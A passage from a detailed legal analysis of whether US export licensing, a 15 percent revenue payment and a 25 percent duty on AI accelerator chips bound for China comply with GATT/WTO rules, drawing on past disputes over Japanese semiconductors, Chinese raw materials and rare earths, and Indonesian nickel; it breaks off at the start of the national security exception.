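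Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids limits on exports "other than duties, taxes or other charges", whether imposed through quotas, export licenses or "other measures". Taxes are exempt because anyone who pays an export tax can ship as much as they like and knows the price in advance, whereas under a quota officials decide how much leaves the country, whatever a seller would pay. Article XI sets no maximum for the tax, so even a rate high enough to stop all trade would be outside the ban.

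The rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to chips for China are restrictions in this sense. Under its 50 percent volume cap, a seller that has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers can send no more than 50,000 to China, at any price. BIS wrote that its conditions are meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, so limiting the quantity is an open purpose of the rule.

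The license requirement is a restriction too. Past panels have accepted licenses only when approval is automatic, and one treated a license as automatic when it was issued on the fifth working day after the application. BIS describes its review of H200 applications as "discretionary", and its license reviews take weeks on average.

Article XI exempts temporary restrictions that prevent or relieve a critical shortage of essential products. BIS's condition that exports must not delay American orders sounds similar, but the rule has no end date and BIS did not claim that the United States faced a critical shortage. The licensing rules therefore probably breach Article XI unless the national security exception in Article XXI excuses them.

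That conclusion does not depend on the charges, because the cap and the discretionary licenses would still be restrictions if the United States stopped collecting money. Article XI would no longer apply if only a tax remained.

### Informal pressure on exporters: Japan's chips in the 1980s

The government never issued a rule requiring the 15 percent payment, which raises a further question. A panel faced a similar problem in an earlier semiconductor dispute.

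In 1986, after American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of selling at unfairly low prices, Japan agreed with the United States to monitor the prices of its chip exports, including exports to countries other than the United States. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, asked companies not to export chips at prices below their own costs. The requests were not binding, and MITI could not refuse a license because a price was too low. But exporters had to report their prices, and those who didn't faced up to six months in prison or a fine of 200,000 yen. MITI also issued quarterly forecasts of demand and urged manufacturers to keep production in line with them.

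The European Economic Community (EEC) complained that the arrangement raised prices for European buyers. Singapore also reported that the price of a common memory chip had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 or more, and Brazil reported increases of 10 to 25 percent. The panel found the price data unclear, but saw some evidence that Japanese export prices had risen.

Japan's defense was that companies were limiting their exports in their own interest, and that the GATT does not regulate private decisions. The panel's report, GATT's *Japan* (1988), rejected this. Article XI refers to "measures", not to laws or regulations, so a request can breach it. Not every request does, and the panel set two conditions:

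- Companies must have enough reason, through incentives or disincentives, to do what the government asks.
- The restriction must depend essentially on government action.

Japan's requests met both conditions. Companies knew that their government had promised the United States a result and that MITI could identify anyone who sold below cost. Some kept selling cheaply at first, and the panel inferred that exporters complied only because MITI increased the pressure in early 1987. It concluded that the requests differed from a binding export control only in form.

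The panel also held that Japan's delays of up to three months in issuing export licenses were themselves a restriction. MITI had been checking prices while it screened applications under the Western allies' security controls. The panel did not rule on the security controls because the EEC had not challenged them.

The GATT's members adopted the report on 4 May 1988, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2006). Japan could have blocked it, since adoption then required the losing side's consent. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that Japan had told the other members it would collect price information only after export. The WTO took over the GATT's text in 1995, and its panels still use these older reports as non-binding guidance.

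### Unwritten demands: Argentina's import rules

*Argentina – Import Measures* (2015) concerned unpublished demands that Argentine officials made of companies in return for letting them import goods. According to the American Society of International Law, the demands included exporting at least as much as they imported and using more local content in products made in Argentina. The European Union, Japan and the United States challenged these demands as "a single unwritten measure", according to the WTO Appellate Body's report. They won, and WTO members adopted the ruling on 26 January 2015.

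A government that challenges an unwritten measure must prove what the measure requires and that it is attributable to the state. The complainants against Argentina relied on officials' public statements, company letters and press reports. Similar evidence exists for the 15 percent payment. Trump described the deal to reporters, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025, in a filing quoted by Capital Brief, that officials "have expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent. The United States would struggle to argue that WTO rules do not cover unpublished demands, because it brought one of the cases against Argentina.

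Argentina also made importers file a sworn declaration and wait for approval. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported that the Appellate Body found this procedure to be a restriction under Article XI. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Appellate Body held that both Article XI and the article on customs formalities can apply to the same procedure, rejecting Argentina's argument that a customs formality could not also be a restriction. BIS's laboratory test for H200s could fail in the same way. Calling it an inspection formality would not stop a panel from also asking whether it restricts exports.

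### The 15 percent payment as a restriction

The absence of a published rule would not protect the 15 percent payment, but the payment is a poor fit for the first condition from the Japanese case. Nvidia seemed to feel little pressure to pay. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told Bloomberg in August 2025, "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses." TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reports that she added Nvidia would not have to pay until it saw a genuine regulatory document. Nvidia's general counsel has said the company never paid.

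A complaining government could argue that BIS can revoke a license without notice, which gives any seller a reason to cooperate, and that some Japanese companies also ignored MITI at first. But MITI responded with tighter monitoring, and nothing similar seems to have followed Nvidia's refusal. The complaint would be stronger if AMD paid because it feared losing its licenses.

Even a demand that met both conditions might fall outside Article XI, which exempts "other charges" whether or not they are in writing. The complaining government would have to argue that the real measure was a refusal to license exports without payment. A panel could instead treat the license as a restriction and the payment as a separate charge. Article XI is therefore a strong basis for challenging American licensing but a weak one for challenging either charge.

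China would also have to consider its own conduct before bringing this claim, because Article XI covers imports as well as exports. If Chinese officials have informally told companies not to buy the H200, the United States could bring its own claim and rely on the Japanese case.

Another possible complaint is secrecy, because Article X of the GATT requires members to promptly publish generally applicable rules on trade charges. The EEC made this complaint against Japan, but the panel did not decide it. The United States could answer that a deal with two named companies is not a general rule. That answer would be harder to defend if the United States extended the deal to other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other sellers of sensitive technology.

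### The charge as an export duty

The GATT has no general ban on export duties, so a member can tax its exports at any rate unless it has promised otherwise, as some countries did when they joined the WTO or in later trade agreements. The main limit is the most-favored-nation rule in Article I, which requires a member to treat every other member's trade as well as it treats any country's.

That rule covers exports as well as imports. The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT 1947)* (1947) applies it to duties and charges on "importation or exportation". The full sentence, reproduced in Global Trade Relations' *GATT 1947 (Edited)*, requires a member to extend any advantage it gives a product "destined for any other country" to like products going to all members. Not having to pay a charge is an advantage, so if a seller owes 15 percent on chips for China and nothing on the same chips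 for Singapore, the United States is treating China's trade worse.

If an American company sells $10 million of identical accelerators to a buyer in each country, it owes $1.5 million on the Chinese sale and nothing on the other. The United States could fix the breach by dropping the charge or by collecting $1.5 million on each sale. Requiring more companies to pay on sales to China, as Bessent suggested, would not fix it, because Article I prohibits discrimination between destinations, not between sellers.

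The United States has three possible defenses. One is that the H20 has no like product, because Nvidia designed it for China and sells other chips elsewhere. Panels decide whether products are alike by comparing their physical properties, uses, customers and tariff classification. An H20 differs from an H100 in performance but does the same kind of work, so a panel could rule either way. The defense is much weaker for the H200, which Nvidia sells in many countries.

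The government could also argue that the payment does not concern American exports, since the H20 can go directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China. The same point helps the government under the Export Clause, but it may help less here because Article I covers charges "in connection with" exportation and does not specify that the goods must leave from the country that collects the money. No well-known WTO ruling settles the issue.

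The remaining defense is that China is a security risk and Singapore is not. Article I leaves little room for that argument because it requires members to extend each advantage "unconditionally". The United States would therefore have to rely on the separate security exception.

The 25 percent duty could also count as a discriminatory export charge if a panel looked past its form. Its text does not single out China, and the duty also applies to an H200 that enters the American market and then leaves for Germany. But a seller can ship chips to Germany directly from Taiwan, while chips for China have to pass through the United States to get the easier license review. The Appellate Body held in *Canada – Autos* (2000) that Article I covers discrimination in practice as well as in wording. China could cite that ruling to argue that the testing rule and the duty together impose a cost on its purchases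 that buyers in other countries avoid.

A panel might not reach the question. In the Japanese case, the panel declined to rule on the EEC's complaint that MITI monitored exports only to some countries. It reasoned that once a measure breaches Article XI, it no longer matters whether the government applies it equally. A panel that found American licensing to be a restriction might likewise not examine whether the licenses are applied equally, but it would still have to consider the charges separately.

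### The charge as a fee for a service

A government can avoid the rules on duties by charging a fee instead, but the GATT limits fees more tightly than export duties. Article VIII covers fees and charges "of whatever character" on imports and exports, apart from import and export duties and certain internal taxes. The WTO's *Fees and Formalities Connected with Importation and Exportation*, a guide to the article and its past use, reproduces its three conditions. A fee must not exceed the approximate cost of the services the government provides, indirectly protect domestic products, or be a tax for "fiscal purposes", meaning to raise revenue. Article VIII specifically mentions licensing and inspection, so a fee for an export license has to meet these conditions.

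The leading case concerned an American fee. From December 1986, US customs charged importers 0.22 percent, and later 0.17 percent, of the value of their goods to cover the cost of processing them. The fee had no upper limit, so at the first rate an importer of $20,000 of goods paid $44 and an importer of $20 million paid $44,000, even if customs did the same work for both. Canada and the EEC complained.

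The United States argued that the fee was lawful if total collections did not exceed the total cost of customs processing. In a report that GATT members adopted in February 1988, the panel held that the relevant cost is that of processing each importer's own entry. A percentage fee without a ceiling therefore breached the GATT whenever it exceeded that cost.

The panel did not think its answer was ideal, since it accepted that a percentage fee was the simplest way to raise the money and distorted trade the least. It still rejected the American reading, because members can add fees of this kind on top of the tariff ceilings they have promised each other, and a generous rule on fees would have made those promises less valuable.

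The panel then checked what the United States had counted as a cost. The customs service had put its commercial operations for fiscal 1987 at $505 million, and the panel removed the items that did not serve the importers who paid:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Costs the United States had counted | $505 million |
| Processing airline passengers | −$51 million |
| Processing imports that were exempt from the fee | −$127 million |
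| The two months before the fee began | −$55 million |
| Costs the fee could recover | $272 million |

Customs had collected about $536 million, nearly twice the permitted total. The panel accepted that estimates can be slightly wrong and that a government can carry a small surplus forward. But it held that a government has to justify each cost it includes.

Congress changed the fee in 1990, setting a minimum of $21 and a maximum of $400 per entry, according to *U.S. Customs Service* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. An importer of $20 million of chips would have owed $400, compared with $5 million under the 25 percent duty.

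Neither chip charge could qualify as a fee under world trade rules, because both rise with the price of the chips and not with any cost to the government. Neither qualifies as a user fee under the Export Clause for the same reason.

A panel would probably accept that BIS provides a service when it reviews a license application, and would then ask what the review costs. The 1988 panel read "services" to include official checks that importers do not want, as long as they are closely connected to customs processing, though it admitted that most fees for such checks are "simply taxes on imports".

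The United States also could not easily argue that a license worth billions to the seller justifies a fee of similar size, because it told the panel in the customs dispute that fees must correspond to the cost of providing a service, not the value of its benefits. It had also objected to other countries' fees. In 1952, it complained that France was using a 0.4 percent tax on imports and exports to fund social benefits for farmers. France admitted the breach and abolished the tax.

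That French case shows how the ban on raising revenue works. The proceeds of the chip charges go to the Treasury for general use. *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, lists profiting from sales to China among the new policy's aims. Trump's remarks to reporters about wanting Nvidia to pay the country are better evidence of that aim.

The United States could argue that Article VIII does not apply to the 15 percent payment because the payment is an export duty, which the article excludes. That argument has some force because the payment is due on each sale and rises with revenue, as a duty would. A license fee would normally be due when a company applies and would be the same however many chips it then sold. But if a panel agreed, it would apply Article I instead, and the United States would have to explain why the payment is due only on sales to China.

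### The 25 percent duty and the promise of zero tariffs

A WTO member commits to a maximum tariff, called the bound duty, on each product listed in its schedule, a document attached to the GATT. Article II prohibits customs duties above that maximum and new charges of other kinds on the same imports, so a member cannot avoid the limit by calling a tariff a surcharge.

The American promise on computer equipment comes from the Information Technology Agreement, which a group of WTO members reached in Singapore in December 1996. They agreed to cut tariffs on a list of products to zero by 2000 and to write the zero rates into their schedules. The benefits extend to all WTO members, including those that never joined.

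The annex to Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register, applies the 25 percent duty to three groups of products, which it identifies by tariff code. The Information Technology Agreement covers all three.

| Tariff code | Products | US bound rate | Rate with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | 0 | 25 percent |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | 0 | 25 percent |
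| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | 0 | 25 percent |

The annex does not list code 8542, under which customs officers normally classify bare integrated circuits. The duty therefore seems to apply to accelerators mounted on boards or inside servers, but not to bare chips. Adding the code would not help the United States at the WTO, because the same agreement also set the rate for that code at zero.

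If the charge is a customs duty, it is a breach, because the bound rate is zero and any duty exceeds it. The United States could not easily deny that the charge is a customs duty, since the annex describes it as part of the "ordinary customs duty treatment" of these products. In 2022, WTO panels found that Trump's earlier Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum also exceeded US bound rates.

Article II allows a member to collect three other kinds of charge on top of a bound duty, and none of them fits:

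- A member can charge imports the equivalent of a tax on domestic goods, but the United States has no matching tax on accelerators made at home.
- It can impose duties against dumping or foreign subsidies, but the secretary of commerce investigated neither.
- It can charge a fee that matches the cost of a service, which the 25 percent duty does not.

The exemptions for most American uses would not bring the duty within the tariff ceiling either. The ceiling applies to each shipment, so letting most imports in duty-free does not offset a tariff on the rest. The exemptions would reduce the amount at stake if a complaining government later sought permission to retaliate.

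The duty is easier to defend under the most-favored-nation rule if a panel treats it as an import tariff. The extra 25 percent applies to chips from all countries, including those with American free trade agreements, so importers pay the same rate on chips from South Korea and Taiwan.

It is less clear who would bring the strongest claim. Taiwan, a WTO member, makes most of the chips but has little reason to sue, because the duty hardly reduces its sales and Taiwan depends on the United States for its security. China has more reason to object and could probably bring the case, since the Appellate Body has not required complaining governments to prove that a measure harms their own exports. But the WTO limits retaliation to the trade that the winner has lost, and China does not sell H200s to the United States.

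### Whether the chips are only passing through

China would have a more direct interest in a claim under Article V, which protects goods in transit. A member must let goods pass through its territory on their way between other countries, without customs duties or unnecessary delays or restrictions. It can charge for transport, administrative expenses caused by the transit, and services at cost, but a 25 percent duty doesn't fall into any of these categories.

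The difficulty is showing that the chips are in transit. Article V covers goods whose passage through a country is only part of a journey that begins and ends elsewhere. The goods can be stored, split into smaller lots or moved to another ship or plane on the way. An H200 that leaves a factory in Taiwan, stops at an American laboratory and continues to a buyer in Shanghai seems to fit. BIS also allows the laboratory to test a sample rather than every chip, so most chips in a shipment may only be stored in a warehouse while they are in the United States.

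The United States would answer that testing is not on that list and that the importer clears the chips into the American market. Goods in transit usually travel under a customs bond and never enter the market. BIS's rule also treats the later shipment as an export from the United States, which suggests a new journey begins there.

China would reply that requiring an import form doesn't end the chips' transit, because the United States itself required the stop and the chips leave unchanged. In *Colombia – Ports of Entry* (2009), a panel read the definition of transit broadly and held that members must allow transit whenever goods are on their way to a third country. It did not consider a case where the intermediate country had itself ordered the detour.

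The answer could depend on the facts of each sale. If Nvidia already has a Chinese buyer and a license when the chips leave Taiwan, the whole trip looks like one journey. If an American distributor imports H200s for its own stock and finds a Chinese customer three months later, the first journey ended in the United States. Most sales probably look like the first example, since the license has to name the buyer.

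A ruling under Article V would lift the duty only on China-bound chips, whereas one under Article II would also lift it for the few American buyers who owe it.

### How the WTO and the US Constitution favor different labels

Calling the charge a tax would help the United States most at the WTO but hurt it most in its own courts. A plain tax on chip exports would avoid the ban on restrictions in Article XI, the cost limit on fees in Article VIII and the zero tariff ceiling in Article II. It would also comply with Article I if the United States charged the same rate for every destination. But the Export Clause forbids Congress from imposing such a tax, even at a uniform rate.

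An import duty gives the government its best argument under the Constitution, because importers owe the money before any export begins, but it directly breaks the American promise of zero tariffs. A fee limited to the cost of a service would in principle satisfy both the Constitution and trade rules, but it would raise very little money, and ECRA's ban on license fees would still apply.

The US government's lawyers also can't safely use one label at the WTO and another at home. If they told a WTO panel that the 25 percent duty was a tax on exports to China, a chip importer could quote them in federal court. The government therefore has a strong reason to keep calling the duty a tariff and to rely on the security exception at the WTO. The table shows the likely result under each label without that exception.

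| Label | GATT rule | 15 percent payment | 25 percent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export restriction | Article XI bans limits other than duties, taxes and charges | Probably exempt as a charge, though the licenses are restrictions | Exempt as a charge, though the licenses and volume cap are restrictions |
| Export duty | Allowed without a promise to the contrary, but Article I requires equal treatment of destinations | Probable breach, because only sales to China owe it | Possible breach, because only chips for China have to pass through the United States |
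| Fee | Article VIII limits it to the approximate cost of a service | Breach | Breach |
| Import duty | Article II limits it to the bound rate, which is zero, and Article V exempts goods in transit | Does not apply, because the payment is due on a sale abroad | Clear breach of Article II and arguable breach of Article V |

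## Checking for promises not to tax exports

The GATT lets members tax their exports as long as they treat all destinations alike, but some governments gave up part of that freedom when they joined the WTO. Governments that joined after 1995 had to negotiate terms with existing members, who could demand promises they had never made themselves. The United States was a founding member and made no promise at the WTO about export taxes. China made a sweeping promise that limits how it can respond to the American chip charges but doesn't affect whether those charges are lawful.

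### China's promise and its 84 exceptions

China joined the WTO in December 2001. Paragraph 11.3 of its accession protocol, which appears in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), requires it to "eliminate all taxes and charges applied to exports", with two exceptions. China may collect fees for services, if the fees comply with Article VIII of the GATT. It may also tax the 84 products listed in Annex 6 of the protocol, up to a maximum rate for each.

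Most of the 84 products on the list are metals, ores and scrap. The maximum export tax rates range from 20 to 50 percent.

| Product | Highest export duty China may charge |
|---|---|
| Tin ores | 50 percent |
| Unwrought nickel | 40 percent |
| Refined copper | 30 percent |
| Tungsten ores | 20 percent |
| Unwrought antimony | 20 percent |
| Rare earths, gallium and germanium | None, because the annex does not list them |
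| Computer chips | None, because the annex does not list them |

In a note to the annex, China further promised not to raise the rates it was then charging, even up to the maximum, except in "exceptional circumstances". It also promised to consult the affected members before any increase.

China therefore could not copy either American charge as an export levy. If a Chinese company sold $20 million of accelerators abroad and Beijing took 25 percent, the $5 million charge would breach paragraph 11.3, even if China charged the same rate on sales to every country. The paragraph's phrase "taxes and charges" is broad enough to cover a share of revenue.

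### The raw materials case

In 2009, the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained about Chinese restrictions on nine industrial materials: bauxite, coke, fluorspar, magnesium, manganese, silicon carbide, silicon metal, yellow phosphorus and zinc. USTR told the panel that China had taxed exports of 36 products in 2002 and 373 in 2009. China taxed all nine materials except silicon carbide, and set export quotas for bauxite, coke, fluorspar, silicon carbide and zinc. The tax rate was 15 percent on fluorspar, according to USTR, and 40 percent on coke.

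An export duty makes a product cheaper at home as well as more expensive abroad. Suppose foreign buyers pay $100 a tonne for coke, a fuel made from coal that steelmakers need. Under a 40 percent duty, the exporter keeps about $71 and pays the government about $29, so it will also accept $71 from a Chinese steel mill. USTR argued that China created this price gap to give its manufacturers cheap materials and an advantage over foreign competitors.

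The complaint also covered a practice that resembles the 15 percent payment, in which Chinese companies bid for shares of some export quotas and the winners paid the government for them. The United States argued that the winners were paying a fee well above the cost of any service. The panel rejected the claim, and the United States appealed. The Appellate Body set aside the panel's findings on a group of claims that included this one, because the complaining governments had not clearly linked each claim to a particular Chinese measure. No binding ruling therefore settles whether a government may sell the right to export. If China challenged the 15 percent payment as an unlawful license fee, the United States would have to argue against the position it took in 2010.

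### Why conservation and health did not excuse the duties

China defended some of its restrictions under Article XX of the GATT, which excuses certain measures that protect health or conserve exhaustible natural resources. It argued that the fluorspar duty and the bauxite quota conserved exhaustible minerals. It defended other duties, including those on coke, magnesium metal and manganese metal, as ways to reduce pollution from producing those materials.

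In July 2011, the panel ruled that the duties on seven materials breached paragraph 11.3 and that Article XX could not excuse them. It also rejected the defenses on their merits. The gap between domestic and foreign prices was a large part of the problem. In passages reproduced in Eurasia Review's *WTO Panel Report On Export Restrictions Of Raw Material In China*, the panel reasoned that an export restriction works like a subsidy to the domestic industries that use a mineral, so they will demand more of it over time. It also saw no clear link between any conservation goal and the levels of China's duty and quota.

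On appeal, China did not challenge the panel's rejection of its defence on the facts, but argued that Article XX should be available in principle. The Appellate Body disagreed in January 2012 in the WTO's *China* (2012). Its main reason was the wording of paragraph 11.3, which lists two exceptions and mentions only one GATT article, Article VIII. The two paragraphs just before it require other Chinese charges to conform with the GATT as a whole. In an earlier case about films and publications, the Appellate Body had let China rely on Article XX to defend a breach of its protocol, but the promise in that case began with words preserving China's right to regulate trade, and paragraph 11.3 has no such words.

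China offered several ways around the text, and the Appellate Body rejected each of them.

| China's argument | The Appellate Body's answer |
|---|---|
| The annex allows higher duties in "exceptional circumstances", which must include the aims in Article XX | The note only lets China raise duties on the 84 listed products, and only up to the maximum rates |
| Paragraph 11.3 refers to Article VIII, and Article XX can excuse a breach of Article VIII | Article VIII does not cover export duties |
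| China promised elsewhere in its accession papers that its charges would conform with WTO rules generally | That promise mainly concerned internal taxes, and the passages on export duties do not mention Article XX |
| Every state has an inherent right to regulate trade | China made an explicit commitment to eliminate these duties, and the general aims of the WTO treaties do not override it |

China's quota on high-grade bauxite, an aluminum ore used in furnace linings, breached the ban on export restrictions in Article XI. China argued that the quota was a temporary response to a critical shortage, which Article XI allows. The Appellate Body held that a temporary measure must last for a limited time and meet a passing need, although the government need not fix the end date in advance. China had kept the quota since at least 2000 and estimated that its reserves would last 16 years. The panel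 had inferred that the quota would probably remain until the ore ran out, and the Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion.

China removed the duties and quotas at issue by January 2013, but it had not given up export taxes on other goods. EUbusiness reported at the time of the final ruling that China was taxing exports on 363 tariff lines, although its protocol allowed them on only 84.

### The rare earths case

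In March 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan filed a second complaint, this time about tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China charged export duties of 5 to 25 percent on these materials. It had also cut its rare earth export quota from about 50,000 tonnes in 2009 to about 30,000 in 2010, and the 2012 quota was about 31,000. At the time, China mined more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, so foreign factories had few other sources.

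China defended the duties on health grounds, because mining rare earths causes serious pollution, and again argued that Article XX applied to paragraph 11.3. In March 2014 the panel followed the earlier ruling, but one of its three members dissented. According to Mondaq, the dissenter accepted China's argument that paragraph 11.3 is an integral part of the WTO Agreement. The majority added that the duties would have failed even if Article XX applied, because China had not shown that they were necessary to protect health.

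The quotas were different because they breached Article XI of the GATT itself, so China could clearly invoke Article XX as a defence. Its case on the facts was stronger than it had been for bauxite, because it also limited how much rare earth its companies could mine and process. China argued that the export quotas supported those limits and served to warn foreign users to look for other suppliers.

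The panel thought the quotas discouraged conservation among Chinese users, who could expect plentiful supplies at low prices. Mondaq's *China's raw materials policy conflicts with WTO obligations* reports that the panel concluded the quotas encouraged extraction within China and secured preferential use for Chinese manufacturers. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August 2014. A conservation measure can restrict exports, but domestic users have to bear a real share of the burden.

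China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties on 1 May 2015. On the same day, it began charging its resource tax on these minerals as a percentage of their value, at 7.5 to 11.5 percent for light rare earths, depending on the region, and 27 percent for medium and heavy ones. Mining companies owed the tax wherever they sold the ore, so it was not a charge on exports. The Export Clause allows a similar tax, as the American filled cheese case shows.

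The European Union and the United States brought a third round of complaints over duties on other raw materials, and the WTO set up a panel in November 2016 (Espa 2018). The panel never issued a report.

### Criticism of the reasoning

Bronckers and Maskus (2014) welcomed the limits on export restrictions but called it "deplorable" to assume that sovereign states can sign away their right to pursue public policies such as environmental protection. Other members keep that right, so Brazil, for example, could tax exports of a polluting metal for any reason, while China could not do so even with good evidence that the tax would save lives. Espa (2012), in *The Appellate Body Approach to the Applicability of Article XX GATT*, asked whether the ruling was a missed opportunity to clarify how the exceptions apply outside the GATT.

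The ruling also means China can defend an export quota on health grounds, because quotas fall under the GATT, but cannot defend an export duty on the same product. This is odd because economists usually consider a duty less harmful, since buyers who need the goods most can still get them by paying more.

One argument for the Appellate Body's ruling is that China's negotiators agreed to a short text with two stated exceptions, and adding a third would have rewritten the bargain. China could also still limit pollution by capping or taxing production, which would have addressed the harm more directly than taxing only exports. The ruling made little practical difference, because the panels rejected China's evidence in both cases. In 2014, the Appellate Body softened its approach, explaining that the lack of a reference to the GATT does not settle the matter alone and that a panel must examine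 each promise in its context.

The reasoning may also keep China from using the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, to justify an export tax, because paragraph 11.3 doesn't mention that article either. No panel has decided the point.

### Other members and their promises

The two rulings interpret China's protocol, so they do not forbid export duties in general. They also place no obligations on the United States, which won both cases.

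Several other members made narrower promises when they joined:

- Mongolia (1997) agreed to phase out its duty on raw cashmere.
- Vietnam (2007) agreed to lower its duties on scrap metal.
- Ukraine (2008) agreed to lower its duties on scrap metal, hides, livestock and some oilseeds.
- Russia (2012) accepted maximum rates on several hundred products, including many raw materials.

The terms of these promises differ between members. Ukraine kept the right to rely on the GATT's exceptions, and in the raw materials case the United States and Mexico pointed to that kind of wording to show that China could have asked for the same. A government that wants to know whether it can tax chip exports therefore has to read its own accession papers.

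Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, joined the WTO in January 2002, a few weeks after China. Trade scholars do not usually count it among the members that gave up export taxes. That is good evidence, but not proof, that Taiwan made no such promise, because these promises can be hard to find in the long report of the working party that negotiated a member's entry. If it made none, WTO rules would let it tax every exported accelerator at any uniform rate. A 10 percent tax would add $2 million to a $20 million order, and American and Chinese buyers alike would owe it.

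Taiwan already collects a much smaller charge, a trade promotion fee of 0.04 percent of the value of exports and imports, or $8 on a $20,000 chip. Another government could raise the objection that succeeded against the American customs fee in 1988.

### A ban compared with a duty: Indonesia's nickel ore

Indonesia has some of the world's largest reserves of nickel, which goes into stainless steel and batteries. It banned exports of the ore and required companies to process it in Indonesia, hoping to attract smelters and factories. The European Union challenged both rules in 2019, according to a USTR summary.

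The panel ruled for the European Union in November 2022. The ban was a plain restriction under Article XI. The processing requirement had the same effect, because a company that must refine its ore at home cannot ship it raw. Indonesia argued that it was relieving a critical shortage. Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne publication, reports that Indonesia gave the panel no grounds for finding one. The ban had lasted about seven years, with breaks in which companies could export lower-grade ore, and the panel held that it was not temporary.

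Indonesia appealed the ruling on 12 December 2022 (The Star, *Indonesia appeals WTO ruling in nickel dispute against EU*, 2022). There was no Appellate Body to hear the appeal, so the ruling never took effect and the ban has continued.

An export duty would probably have been lawful for Indonesia, a founding member of the WTO that made no promise like China's not to tax exports. Between 2017 and 2019 it charged 10 percent on the low-grade ore it allowed out. A high enough duty could have kept most of the ore in the country. The American volume cap on H200s has the same legal weakness as Indonesia's ban.

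### Export-tax clauses in trade agreements

Many trade agreements restrict export taxes between the countries that sign them, whatever those countries promised at the WTO. Article 2.15 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) forbids each country to tax or impose charges on exports to the other two, unless the same tax or charge applies to goods used at home. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes Japan, Vietnam and Malaysia, has a similar clause with listed exceptions. So do the European Union's agreements with Japan and South Korea. The European Union's founding treaties ban all export duties between member states.

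These clauses do not help China, because they protect only exports to the countries that signed them, and China has no free trade agreement with the United States. Neither American charge falls directly on chips sold to Canada or Mexico. A possible exception is an H200 that enters the American market and then goes to a server factory in Mexico. The importer might owe the 25 percent duty on it with no refund, while an identical chip bound for a large American data center is exempt. Mexico could argue that this is a charge on exports that does not apply equally to domestic use. The United States would answer, as it would under the Export Clause, that the importer owes the duty on arrival.

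The clauses could matter more if the United States tried to make its charges comply with the GATT. Collecting 15 percent on chip sales to every country would end the discrimination against China, but it would breach the USMCA by also applying to Canada and Mexico. The government could exempt those two countries and rely on Article XXIV of the GATT, which allows members of a free trade area to treat one another better than outsiders. Each exemption would reduce revenue and make it easier to avoid the charge by shipping chips through an exempt country.

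A USMCA complaint would also be harder to ignore than a WTO complaint. USMCA panels issue final reports, whereas a party to a WTO dispute can delay the result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

### Why China restricts exports instead of taxing them

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, but paragraph 11.3 bars it from taxing their export, even in response to a charge on American chips. The paragraph also bars export taxes on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Antimony is one of the few strategic metals whose export China may tax, but the rate cannot exceed 20 percent, which would raise $2 million on $10 million of metal. China would also have to charge buyers in every WTO country the same rate, so the tax could not single out the United States.

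Licensing has none of these limits in practice. Officials can approve one buyer and refuse another, or hold up an application without giving a reason. When it joined the WTO, China did promise to eliminate discretionary export licensing that could not be justified under the GATT, and its controls on rare earths probably breach Article XI, as the American controls on chips do. But a government can defend a breach of the GATT under the treaty's exceptions, including the one for security. An export tax on rare earths would instead breach China's accession protocol, where those exceptions may not apply. China's promise therefore gives it a legal reason to restrict exports through licensing rather than a tax.

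In December 2024, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it began requiring licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025, it announced controls on five more, as well as on processing technology and some battery materials. It also extended its rules to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

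China suspended the October measures for a year as part of a deal that followed a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, it announced an extension of only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, links the announcement to an extension of the wider trade truce. The suspension never covered the April licensing rules, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A separate notice extended the pause on the 2024 ban but left in force the part that covers American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

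| Control | Goods | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military users and uses |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with a license needed for each export |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

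All three sets of controls predate the 25 percent duty and grew out of earlier disputes over American export controls and tariffs. But China has them ready if it decides to respond to the chip charges, and the short extensions let it threaten every few weeks to use them.

The promise in paragraph 11.3 would have some force even while the WTO's Appellate Body has no members. If the United States won a case against a Chinese export tax, China could block the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. But the tax would have to apply to every destination, so the European Union and Japan could sue too. They and China have joined the interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration, so a ruling in their favor would bind China.

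In a case over China's licensing controls, by contrast, Japan or the European Union could show a breach of Article XI fairly easily. China would then have to argue that its security required the controls, as the United States would in defending its own licensing of chips.

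## Testing the national security defense

The American license rules and the 25 percent duty probably breach the GATT, and so does the 15 percent payment if the government collects it. Article XXI excuses a breach that a government commits to protect its security. This defense is reasonable for the license rules but weak for the charges, because panels examine each measure separately and a payment does not change what a chip can do.

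### What Article XXI(b) requires

Article XXI(b) leaves a member free to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fit at least one of three clauses. It must:

- relate to nuclear materials;
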